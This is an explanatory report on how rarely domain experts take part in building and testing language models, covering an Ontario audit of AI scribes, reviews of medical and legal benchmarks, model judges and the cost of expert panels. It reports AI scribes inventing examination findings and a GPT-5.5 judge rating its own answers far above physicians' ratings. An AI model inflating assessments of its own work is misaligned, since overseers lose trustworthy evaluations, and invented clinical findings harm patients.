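# Why domain experts are rarely included in building and testing language models, and what it costs in money and time to include them

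## Who counts as a domain expert, and where could one take part?

Large language models are computer programs that learn patterns from large collections of text and use them to write answers, summaries and documents. Companies and public bodies build products on them for medicine, law, teaching, engineering and science. In those fields, a fluent answer can be wrong in ways that only a trained reader is likely to notice, so developers sometimes bring in domain experts, such as doctors, lawyers or teachers, to help build or test a model. Most of the detailed research on this practice concerns medicine and law.

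Ontario's purchase of AI scribes shows the kind of judgement that domain experts supply. An AI scribe listens to a conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts the medical note. Before approving any suppliers, Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, gave all bidders the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals checked the resulting notes. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the reviewers reported that some notes named a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed and some left out details of the patient's mental health. Some also contained invented findings, such as "no masses found", although nobody in the recording had discussed masses.

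A careful listener with no medical training might well spot a wrong drug name, but the invented finding is harder to catch. A lay reader sees harmless reassurance, while a clinician sees a record of an examination, which the next doctor may therefore skip. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three commercial scribes, describes a similar case in which a clinician explicitly retracted a treatment, but two of the products recorded it as care the patient had received.

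According to JMIR, a publisher of digital health research, physicians objected that the Ontario report did not account for the review doctors should give every AI-generated note, and one pointed out that the tests dated from 2024. That is a fair point about how much harm the scribes do in practice. But a clinician still has to notice the errors, and the auditor found that Ontario did not require doctors to confirm in the software that they had reviewed the notes.

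### The expert and the people who resemble one

A domain expert is a person with professional training or long practice in the field where people use a model. *Appendix A* of the voluntary AI risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the term slightly more broadly, to include scholars who know about a sector as well as practitioners who work in it. Under either definition, the label depends on the task. For example, a dietitian is a domain expert when a chatbot advises someone with Crohn's disease, but not when it drafts a lease.

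Crowdworkers do small paid tasks through online platforms. Researchers screen them, but may not ask about their profession. For *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), a study in which people marked errors in machine-written text, the researchers chose workers who had English as a first language and a near-perfect approval record, then gave them a detailed tutorial. That is sensible for finding contradictions and repetition, but it wouldn't show whether a worker can read a blood test. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) leaves crowdworkers out of its comparison because its material needs specialised knowledge that they might not have. A crowdworker may be a qualified nurse, but the person hiring can't know that without checking.

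AI researchers know why models invent facts and how to measure the problem, but that doesn't tell them that a particular dose is too high. Where the model's task is AI research, they are the domain experts. Ordinary users have another kind of knowledge. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked dietitians, maths teachers and people who had used services like theirs to write criteria for judging chatbot answers. The professionals focused on what an answer should contain, while the users cared more about layout, plain wording and whether the advice fitted their budget. Users are probably the better judges of those things.

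Experts are hardest to distinguish from developers who have picked up some of the field. The sociologist Harry Collins spent years among gravitational-wave physicists and came to argue with them about technical matters, although he was not a physicist. In *Expertise revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) call this ability interactional expertise and distinguish it from contributory expertise, which people who do the work have. They conjecture that someone immersed deeply enough in the talk of a field could become indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. If they are right, a developer could in principle learn to judge a model's answers as well as a professional does, since the answers are text.

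But the immersion they have in mind is long, and they warn against invoking interactional expertise without independent grounds for it. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* that the developers of a teaching chatbot took over grading from the experts. Those developers' preparation amounted to roughly a few workshops, which is much less than long immersion.

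### Eight points at which an expert can take part

Evaluation means any organised test, before or after release, of what a model or a product built on one does. Experts can contribute to evaluation and to the building that comes before it. They can help decide what the system is for, supply examples, write reference answers and scoring criteria, grade outputs, probe for dangerous failures, approve release and review real use.

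The biggest factor in cost is whether an expert's work remains useful when the version changes. The unit for comparing costs is the expert-hour, one hour of one domain expert's working time. An expert-hour spent writing a reference answer can serve every later version, while an expert-hour spent grading covers only one version's outputs. New versions come often, because a product changes whenever its developer rewrites the instructions behind it or the company that supplies the underlying model updates that model.

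Domain experts can help **decide what the system is for**. A lawyer can tell a team which questions a legal chatbot should refuse and which ones need a human lawyer the same day. OpenAI took similar advice from psychiatrists and psychologists on when ChatGPT should create safety summaries of sensitive conversations and how long it should take the earlier context into account. A team does this work once, then revisits it if the product gets new users or tasks.

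Experts can **supply examples** from their practice, such as typical questions, letters or consultations. Developers often use these for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on discharge letters by its own doctors so that the model learns their form and level of detail. Developers can reuse the examples on the model's successor, so this is mostly one-off work, with additions when practice changes. It is also easy to leave to engineers. NIST, for example, names domain experts among the people who design, deploy and monitor a system, but does not name them in its list for building the model, even though it calls their guidance on development potentially essential in the same appendix.

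**Writing reference answers.** The expert writes or approves the answer that a good practitioner would give. Examples and answers that experts have written or approved, and that developers treat as correct, are called gold-standard data. They often become part of a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which developers use to compare models. A simple benchmark might consist of questions about drug interactions, each with an answer that pharmacists have approved, and a score equal to the share of questions a model gets right. Once the experts have written a benchmark, developers can run it on any number of model versions. However, its answers can become outdated as guidelines change, and a high score means less if the published questions were in the model's training data.

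**Writing scoring criteria.** Many professional questions have no single right answer, so a benchmark needs a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often weighted, for scoring an answer. For a reply about chest pain, a rubric might give ten points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and two for plain wording. The more specific a rubric is, the more expertise it contains. In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, one dietitian wrote that the answer to a question about weight loss should not include specific diets such as ketogenic or intermittent fasting. For the same question, a language model wrote that the answer should advise against harmful or unsustainable diet plans. A scorer must already know which diets are harmful to apply the model's criterion, but not to apply the dietitian's.

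Writing a rubric is mostly one-off work, but the same study found that people revise their criteria once they see real outputs, which researchers call criteria drift. The dietitian added two more diets to the list after reading an answer that recommended them. So a rubric needs at least a second pass, and it may need another if a new version of the system makes new mistakes.

**Grading outputs.** The grader reads the outputs of one version of the model and either scores each one or picks the better of two, which is called comparative judgement. Each new version produces new answers, so the grading has to be done again. Even competent graders disagree, and inter-rater agreement measures how often, or how closely, two people's verdicts on the same output match.

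Suppose two pharmacists each mark the same ten answers safe or unsafe and match on eight. That sounds good, but if each of them called eight of the ten safe, many matches would have come about by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching verdicts and p_e is the share expected by chance. In the example p_o is 0.80 and p_e is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A low value may mean that the graders are careless, the instructions are vague, or the profession has no settled view. Vague instructions are the easiest of these to fix. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a study of people and models labelling which features of a service a sentence praises or criticises, measured agreement after each batch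 and refined rules such as how to treat job titles.

Grading is the work that developers most want to automate, because it has to be repeated. One way is to use a model judge, a language model that scores or ranks another model's outputs, a method researchers call LLM-as-a-judge. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) includes the full instruction for one. The judge receives the transcript of a consultation and the AI-generated note, and must answer yes or no to whether the note contains an error that a clinician should know about. An error counts if it would give a clinician a meaningfully different understanding of the patient than the transcript supports. For example, the judge should answer yes if the note treats a diagnosis as settled when the doctor was still considering it.

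Such an instruction gives the model a clinician's standard but doesn't guarantee that the model applies it as a clinician would. To check, developers need a calibration sample, a subset of outputs that experts judge themselves, so that developers can measure and correct the model judge's errors. *One note in three* used a similar method. AI models proposed errors in the scribes' notes, other models tried to refute them, and two clinicians then judged blind samples. The clinicians' samples did not overlap, so the study can't show how often the two would have agreed. A calibration sample is smaller than a full round of grading, but developers need to renew it when the judge changes or when the product starts to make different kinds of mistakes.

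**Probing for dangerous failures.** In probing, often called red-teaming, the expert looks for cases where the system fails dangerously, whereas grading shows how it does on ordinary ones. A pharmacist might mention two medicines in passing, several messages apart, to see whether the chatbot notices that they interact. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models*, count finding subtle failures among the main contributions of experts in fields such as health care. A developer can store a prompt that caused a failure and run it on every later version, but looking for failures that nobody has thought of yet requires a person each time.

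Domain experts can take part in **approving each release**. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains that, under English health service standards, makers of health software and the organisations that deploy it must each nominate a Clinical Safety Officer, a senior clinician with current professional registration. The standards do not bind every digital product. Where they apply, the officer signs off the clinical safety of each release, according to the consultancy 8fold Governance.

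**Reviewing real use.** After release, experts can read samples of real conversations, look into complaints and check whether the system still behaves as it did in testing. This work continues for as long as people use the product, even if the version doesn't change. It differs from the checking that Ontario's doctors should do on their own notes, because correcting a note protects only one patient. The scribe will keep making the same mistake unless the correction reaches someone who can change the scribe.

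### Supplying data, judging outputs, having a say

Experts who take part at the same stage can have different amounts of influence. They may only supply data, by writing answers or labeling examples that the developers use as they choose. They may judge outputs, which lets them say when something is wrong. Or they may have a say in decisions, including what the system should do and whether it is fit to release. Szymanski and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they argue that experts should be co-designers and not just data providers.

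Public accounts of work with experts can describe any of these roles. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes physicians who review example responses, set out ideal behaviour and identify failure modes, so they both supply data and judge. Ophthalmology Times reports that physician advisers tested conversations with OpenAI's product for clinicians before release, but they may have had no power to delay it. The mental health specialists who advised on safety summaries came closer to the decisions, but OpenAI says they "helped inform" them, and a company can overrule an adviser more easily than a safety officer who must sign off on the release.

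Official guidance can leave the matter just as open. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), which sets out the main recommendations of the institute's framework, recommends that organisations consult domain experts "as necessary", depending on how much risk they are willing to bear. In Ontario, the medical evaluators did judge the scribes' notes, and their marks counted towards each vendor's total. But Supply Ontario set no minimum mark for accuracy, so a vendor could have scored zero for accuracy and still been approved.

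## How rare is expert involvement?

Ontario did at least have medical professionals read the notes before it approved the scribes. Reviews of how common such involvement is measure different things. Some count the methods researchers use to score benchmarks, others count the people on a panel, and hardly any examine what those people could decide. Together, they suggest that, at least in published medical research, studies more often use a very small expert panel than no experts at all.

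### Benchmarks from the main AI conferences

The broadest count covers all fields. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They used keywords and a language model to narrow 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 down to 522. Then 29 AI specialists chose which of those to include and recorded how each benchmark worked.

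Exact matching was the most common way to score answers. A program gives the point only if the model's answer is identical to a stored one. Of the 445 benchmarks, 81.3% used this method at least in part, while 17.1% used a model judge and 13.0% used human ratings. Only 1.8% relied on human ratings alone.

These figures do not count domain experts directly, and they could overstate or understate expert involvement. A human rater may be a crowdworker or one of the benchmark's own authors, so domain experts scored the answers in at most 13.0% of benchmarks, and probably in far fewer. But a benchmark scored by exact matching can still contain a lot of expert work. If a question comes from a medical licensing exam, doctors probably wrote it and agreed on the answer, so a program that checks for option C relies on their judgement. Human exams and other existing sources supplied material for 38.2%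 of the benchmarks.

But those doctors were only weakly involved, because they wrote the question to test students and never saw how a model answered it. A multiple-choice question also can't show that a model invents examination findings, because the model only has to pick an option. According to Bean and colleagues, 42.6% of benchmarks took data from earlier benchmarks. Reusing data saves money, but it lets a team assemble a medical test without any doctor looking at the material again, even if treatment has changed since.

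Under 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query from a request in plain language. A medical equivalent might be drafting a note from a real consultation. Such a task rarely has a single reference answer, so someone who knows the field has to decide whether the note is acceptable. Most benchmark creators chose tasks they could score without an expert.

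This evidence has several limits. Many of the benchmarks test general abilities, such as reasoning (18.5%) or writing code (5.7%), and a computer scientist who sets a coding test is the domain expert. The corpus ends in 2024. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and may miss those in specialist venues such as medical journals, where doctors are probably more involved. Two reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a variant of kappa), so the decimal places in the percentages mean little.

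### The people on healthcare panels

Several reviews have counted the human evaluators in healthcare studies. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, examined 49 healthcare studies that used model judges. The median number of human evaluators was 2. Thirteen studies had none, and the median among the other 36 was 3. Only five had 20 or more.

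Researchers often choose a model judge to save experts' time, so small panels are expected in these studies. But the studies particularly need an expert check, because a judge may miss the same errors as the model it scores. Thirteen of the studies had no human evaluator to catch such errors. In the others, some evaluators may not have been domain experts. Some were specialists with decades of experience, but others were graduate students, and six studies did not give the evaluators' credentials.

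When researchers do ask people to judge a model's medical answers, they nearly always ask clinicians, as Yang, Ko and Woo found in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (2026). Of the 71 studies reviewed, 56 used only clinicians and nine mixed clinicians with others, such as patients or researchers. Three used no clinicians, and three did not describe their evaluators clearly.

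The panels were small, however. Adding up the review's categories gives 22 studies with one or two evaluators, 25 with three to five and 21 with six or more, while three did not clearly report the number. Yang and colleagues included only studies with human evaluation, so their review shows how large the panels were but cannot show how often researchers do without one.

A panel made up entirely of experts can still lack some of the expertise its task requires. In 51 of the 71 studies, all the evaluators were clinicians from a single specialty. Three orthopaedic surgeons may be excellent judges of advice about a knee replacement but miss a problem that a diabetes nurse would spot. Some studies also asked clinicians whether an answer was easy for patients to understand, which patients can probably judge better.

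Earlier studies also used small panels. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024) reviewed 142 of them in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* and found that most had 20 or fewer evaluators and only three had more than 50. The median was lowest, at two evaluators, for clinical decision support (tools that help clinicians with diagnosis or treatment), compared with four for patient education. Mistakes in decision support may be among the most harmful, but Tam and colleagues suggest that it needs more highly qualified evaluators, who are harder and more expensive to recruit.

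These reviews count people, but expert-hours would be a better measure, because two doctors who each spend a month on a project contribute far more than twenty who each spend an hour.

### A figure that is easy to misread

Medical benchmarks seem to involve experts more often than a quick reading of the main review would suggest. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored 56 medical benchmarks against 46 criteria, including whether medical experts had helped develop the benchmark. According to the review, only 23% explicitly report expert involvement, often without giving the experts' roles or qualifications, and 16% do not mention it. The review doesn't explain the other 61%, so a reader could easily conclude that about three-quarters of the benchmarks had no expert involvement.

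The review's scoring key suggests instead that more than four in five benchmarks reported at least some expert involvement. A benchmark gets 0 if its documents do not mention medical experts, 1 if they mention experts briefly without clear roles, and 2 if they clearly describe the experts' qualifications and tasks. The description of the 23% fits a score of 1, so the unexplained 61% probably scored 2.

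That still isn't proof of careful review. Ma and colleagues relied on public documents, which may leave out experts who took part or make a brief consultation sound more substantial than it was. In a version of their analysis covering 53 benchmarks, 31 lacked any clear process for auditing the data or having experts review it. A doctor, for example, might help choose the topics but never see the finished questions. If an answer marked as correct is wrong, the benchmark penalises every model that gets the question right.

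### Law and other fields

The evidence from law consists of general descriptions and individual projects. According to *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025), most legal benchmarks rely on existing datasets from legal competitions or public collections of legal texts, although legal professionals wrote new material for some. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) notes that expert evaluation of model-written answers remains limited. Both descriptions resemble the pattern in Bean and colleagues' review, but neither measures how often lawyers take part.

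Individual legal projects vary widely. For *GreekBarBench* (2025), two licensed Greek lawyers marked five models' answers to each of 87 bar exam questions. Each of the 435 answers received separate marks for its use of the facts, the laws it cited and its analysis, for a total of 1,305 marks.

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) hired seven licensed Korean lawyers for a narrower job. The lawyers read models' reasoning on 44 legal problems, which contained 300 separate issues, and checked whether the model had covered each issue and reached the right conclusion. They were not asked whether the reasoning was good overall, so they had no place to record that an answer covered every issue but would be useless to a client.

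*PLawBench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of practical legal work, recruited 39 legal experts to write questions and reference answers. They were practising lawyers and doctoral candidates, all of whom had passed the national qualifying exam. The researchers then chose 17 as senior annotators because their work best matched the researchers' requirements and way of reasoning. This probably made the material more consistent, but it also meant that the researchers decided which experts' judgement would carry more weight.

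All three projects set out to use lawyers, so they can't show how many other projects did not. None of the reviews counts experts separately in education, finance, engineering or the natural sciences either, and the medical figures may not apply to those fields. Medical researchers may be more likely than others to consult practitioners, because medicine has strict licensing and a long tradition of testing new treatments. In engineering and the sciences, the people who build a test may be practitioners themselves.

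### Projects with dozens or hundreds of experts

A few projects involve experts on a much larger scale. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical benchmark built with the help of 239 physicians. The team turned 1,407 published case reports into 6,605 questions and plans to update the benchmark twice a year so that models can't have memorised the answers. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians on HealthBench, and 49 clinicians from 14 specialties contributed to MedHELM, another medical benchmark. Leading laboratories also buy expert work through contractors.

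Such projects are rare, though. HealthBench is one of the five studies in Li and colleagues' review with twenty or more evaluators. Of the others, 21 had between one and four evaluators and ten had between five and nineteen, so those 31 studies had at most 274 evaluators between them, and HealthBench alone had almost as many. Most of the studies in the review had a handful of evaluators or none, so a reader who follows only the best-known benchmarks could wrongly conclude that large panels are standard.

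A large group doesn't guarantee close attention to each item, either. The *LiveClin* physicians worked alongside AI models, so the size of the group doesn't show how much of each question was their own work, even though an equal split would have given each physician a manageable 28 or so questions.

Even a fairly large panel may be unable to check much of a benchmark. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) tests how well models answer medical questions when given misleading information. The researchers asked 14 clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers from seven countries to review a sample of 100 tasks, and used 89 completed reviews. They said they checked a sample instead of the whole benchmark partly because clinicians had limited time. The panel averaged three years of experience after qualifying, so senior specialists were probably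 even harder to get.

### Where the claim holds

The largest medical benchmark projects and the leading laboratories do use experts. Experts also take part in ordinary published healthcare studies, but in small numbers. The exception is research that uses models as judges, where about a quarter of the studies had no human evaluators.

Much less is known about expert involvement at companies that build products on other companies' models, although these are the products many doctors, lawyers and teachers use. The reviews mainly cover published research, and small companies have little reason to publish their internal tests. In Li and colleagues' review, one of the 49 studies described a system in production. Expert involvement was weak in Ontario's scribes and in the teaching chatbot whose developers took over the grading, but two cases can't show how common this is.

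Experts seem to be involved most often in writing questions and reference answers, and less often in grading. This comparison is rough, because the best evidence on how benchmarks are developed comes from medicine, while the figure for human ratings covers benchmarks of every kind. It does fit the difference in cost, since grading has to be repeated for each new version of a model. The reviews don't include comparable counts for approving releases or reviewing real use.

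The reviews' counts also don't show how much influence the experts had. An evaluator who scores answers out of five is counted the same as one who can stop a release. In most of the work the reviews describe, experts supply data or judge outputs. They may well influence decisions even less often than they grade outputs, but so far the evidence for that comes from individual cases.

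## Does leaving experts out change the result, and how many are needed?

A shortage of experts matters only if they would have judged differently from the people or programs that replaced them. In health, the evidence suggests they often would. But experts disagree with each other, so one expert's opinion is an unreliable standard, and a dependable verdict can cost several times as much.

### What experts notice

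In an early test, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues wrote 25 questions on diet and 25 on mental health. They collected two answers to each, one from GPT-4o and one from the older GPT-3.5-turbo. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to each question in their field and explained why. GPT-4, acting as the model judge, did the same.

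GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60% of the time, while choosing at random would give about 50%. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%, so GPT-4 matched an expert's choice 11 or 12 percentage points less often than another expert did.

Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert dietitian or psychologist raised its agreement with the experts by only four percentage points, to 68% in dietetics and 64% in psychology. With 25 questions per field, that gain is equivalent to one question in each. The abstract gives only these higher figures, which slightly overstate the agreement GPT-4 reached without the instruction. The instruction also lowered agreement with the psychologists about which answer was clearer, from 70% to 40%, although that comparison used only some of the questions.

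The experts' explanations are more informative than the percentages. One dietitian caught a misleading claim about carbohydrates and risk. A psychologist called one answer "Like harmful, bad" because it told the reader what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed problems of this kind. Its explanations mostly repeated details from the answers and noted whether they followed the question's instructions. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer. One psychologist, however, preferred a short answer because extra information might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

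Szymanski and colleagues then gave the same choices to ten lay people per field, recruited online, who agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time. A developer who had tested this judge against crowdworkers would have concluded that it worked well. The models in the study are now obsolete, so its percentages are mainly of historical interest, but developers can still make the same mistake with any judge.

In law, the missing knowledge can be as basic as how a court works. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, re-examined two datasets of European Court of Human Rights cases that researchers had used to train and test programs that predict whether the court will find a violation. In the older dataset, 3,549 training cases were labelled "no violation", but the label was correct for only 652 of them. Most of the rest were inadmissible, meaning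 the court never decided whether anyone's rights had been violated. A lawyer is unlikely to confuse an inadmissible case with one the government won. The newer dataset was much better, with 726 correct labels out of 762.

### The comparison with newer models

Model judges have improved a great deal since GPT-4, but they still don't rank answers as specialists do. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians. The study had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, without knowing which system had written which. Physicians saw only questions in their own specialties. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs.

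The models and the physicians generally ranked OpenEvidence first, but they ordered the others differently. The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Averaged over five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, tau was 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude and −0.200 for GPT-5.5, which rated its own answers far higher than the physicians did. Combining the three models into a jury gave −0.067, so using more models did not make up for leaving out physicians.

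These figures probably exaggerate the gap. With only four systems to rank, reversing two adjacent systems cuts tau from 1 to 0.67. The physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally for accuracy, so a judge could lose that much just for putting those two in the opposite order.

GPT-5.5's ranking is harder to dismiss, because the physicians placed it last on all five qualities. But its answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, so a preference for longer answers may explain some of their disagreement with the judge. OpenEvidence also had an interest in the outcome. It sent out the surveys, and about half the physicians had accounts with it, although it still came first among those who did not.

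*The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a smaller study, points the other way. Five experts compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. A GPT-5.5 judge matched an individual expert's choice 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other only 58% of the time. The judge also chose the same report as the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs. With so few pairs, the 68% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. The result is still believable, because if experts can barely agree on which report is better, a model may predict their majority view as well as any one of them does.

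The type of task seems to matter a lot. In the healthcare studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, agreement scores for model judges ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 on structured documentation, but from 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning. The studies used different measures, so these ranges are only roughly comparable.

High agreement can also hide the errors that matter most. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) describes a judge that labelled 105 answers from recent models as faithful or unfaithful descriptions. The judge matched the researchers on 102 answers (97%), but it called every answer faithful, so it missed all three that the researchers considered inaccurate. Cohen's kappa for those labels is 0, because a judge that always gives the same verdict does no better than chance. Similarly, if an AI scribe invents a finding in one note out of fifty, a judge that approves every note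 will agree with the doctors 98% of the time.

### What different people look for

The result of an evaluation can depend on who writes the scoring criteria. Szymanski and colleagues compared criteria written by five dietitians, five maths teachers, ten lay users and five language models, before and after each saw three answers.

The dietitians wrote an average of 1.2 criteria about diet safety before seeing the answers and 2.0 afterwards. The models also averaged 1.2 before seeing the answers, but only 0.2 afterwards, and the lay users wrote none. Before seeing the answers, the dietitians also wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about follow-up questions, because good advice depends on a client's history and state of mind. The models wrote no criteria of this kind. They tended to base their criteria on the text they were given, so their criteria often missed what an answer had left out.

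Experts and models sometimes wrote opposing criteria. On an algebra problem, one teacher wanted the chatbot to stop after the first hint so that the student could try the next step, while a model wrote a criterion that rewarded a step-by-step breakdown of what came next. Under the model's criterion, a chatbot that did the work for the student would score higher than one that taught the student to do it. The models in this study were from 2024 and had minimal instructions, so newer ones might write better criteria. The study also had only five experts per field, too few to represent a profession.

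Developers also bring a different purpose to the task. In the teaching chatbot project that Szymanski and colleagues observed, the technical lead described trying one criterion after another to find ones that gave the models different scores. That is sensible when choosing between two models, since a criterion that both pass or both fail doesn't help with the choice. But a criterion that both fail may be the one that teachers care about most.

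### How much experts disagree

HealthBench is a medical benchmark that OpenAI built with physicians, who judged whether a model's response met a particular criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these grades from 186 physicians and found that they disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. If experts reliably saw what others miss, they would presumably have agreed more often.

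The physicians agreed on more than three-quarters of cases, but they answered "met" 77% of the time, so two of them answering at random in those proportions would agree on about 65%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore roughly 0.36, well short of a settled professional standard.

Differences in how strictly physicians grade explain little of the disagreement. The identity of the physician accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in grades. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points, so finding and replacing unusually harsh or lenient graders would do almost nothing to reduce it.

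The criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variation, mainly because some criteria are easier to meet than others. It accounted for much less of the disagreement among physicians, between 3.6% and 6.9% depending on the method. Better-worded criteria may therefore reduce the disagreement somewhat, but are unlikely to remove most of it.

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% of the variation to the individual case, and interpret it as a mixture of inconsistency and physicians reacting differently to particular cases. This seems too pessimistic, because their calculation has no separate term for the case, so the remainder also includes real differences between responses that met a criterion and responses that did not. For yes-or-no grades, the variance within a case is half the rate at which pairs of graders disagree, or about 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement still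 makes up a large share of the variation, roughly 60%.

The most useful clue is missing context. For 8,526 of the cases, other physicians had already recorded whether the question involved any uncertainty, and of what kind:

| What the question involved | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

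Physicians disagreed no more than usual on questions to which medicine has no clear answer, perhaps because they know where the uncertainties lie and agree that a good response should admit them. Missing information more than doubled the odds of disagreement. For example, if someone asks whether a painkiller is safe but doesn't say whether they are pregnant, one physician may fail the response for not asking, while another may judge it on the facts given.

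A benchmark's writers could add the missing facts to its questions, which would probably make grading more consistent. But real patients often leave facts out, and the benchmark would no longer test whether a chatbot notices when they do.

Even this distinction explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and nothing else the researchers tried explained much more. Physicians agreed more on clearly good and clearly bad responses than on borderline ones, but that is partly true by definition, since a response looks borderline when its graders disagree.

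No physician graded the same case twice, so we can't tell from the data how often physicians would disagree with their own earlier grades. The rate could be high. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-read breast biopsies with abnormal but not cancerous cells and repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Experts disagree with each other, so a developer who consults one physician might well have gotten a different opinion from another. That doesn't make experts interchangeable with lay people. The dietitians and psychologists in the 2024 research disagreed with each other about a quarter of the time, but they still agreed with each other more than with GPT-4.

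### How many are enough?

The usual remedy is to average several experts' ratings, so that their individual quirks partly cancel out. Reliability, in the statistical sense, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers and not from who happened to rate them. It runs from 0 to 1. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliability grows with the number of raters:

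R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one person's ratings, k is the number of people, and R is the reliability of their average. Rearranging it gives the number of people needed to reach a chosen target:

k = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

Suppose one clinician's ratings have a reliability of 0.43 and the target is 0.8, a common benchmark for a dependable measure. Then k = (0.8 × 0.57) / (0.43 × 0.2), which is 5.3, so the developer needs six clinicians. The gains shrink as the panel grows:

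| Clinicians rating each answer | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.82 |
| 12 | 0.90 |

Li and colleagues and Borgohain and Mariathas both quote 0.43 as the agreement between clinicians on the MedHELM benchmark, but neither paper specifies whether it describes one clinician's ratings or an average. If it is the reliability of two clinicians' average, one clinician's reliability is only about 0.27, and the developer needs eleven clinicians. HealthBench avoids this ambiguity because it reports kappa for pairs of graders, which describes individual grades. Putting its kappa of roughly 0.36 into the formula gives about seven physicians.

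Either way, the number of evaluators needed is well above the number typically used. Among healthcare studies of model judges that used any evaluators, the median was three, which would give a reliability of about 0.69 under the assumptions in the table.

Disagreement therefore multiplies the expert time needed for grading. In the study by Feng and colleagues, physicians took a median of 127 seconds to compare two answers. At that pace, one physician would need about 35 hours to make 1,000 comparisons for each version of the model. If six physicians each made all 1,000, they would need about 212 hours in total. Checking a long medical note or a contract would take much longer.

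A developer doesn't always need to pay several experts to grade each item. If the aim is only to find out which of two models is better overall, one grader on each of 1,000 questions is usually better than six on each of 167, because individual graders' quirks tend to average out across many questions. Several experts per item are most valuable when each verdict matters by itself, such as when they approve a reference answer or decide whether a particular failure is dangerous.

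Another saving is to start with two graders per case and add a third only when they disagree. This gives the same majority verdict as having three people grade every case, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. At HealthBench's rate of disagreement, it would take about 2.2 grades per case instead of 3.

The formula also assumes that experts make mistakes independently. Six surgeons may all overlook the same drug interaction, in which case their answers will be highly consistent but wrong. A pharmacist might catch the interaction, so adding a second kind of expert may sometimes help more than adding a fourth or fifth surgeon.

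### When the model is right and the expert is wrong

All these comparisons treat experts as the standard, which becomes harder to justify as models improve. In theoretical physics, a model has already corrected the experts who tested it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists around the world. Each had a definite answer that a leading expert would typically need about a day or less to find. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them.

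Astra's score looked lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. They then went back to the experts who had supplied the problems, and the experts' solutions turned out to contain subtle errors. Once the experts had fixed them, Astra's answer was correct in each of these cases.

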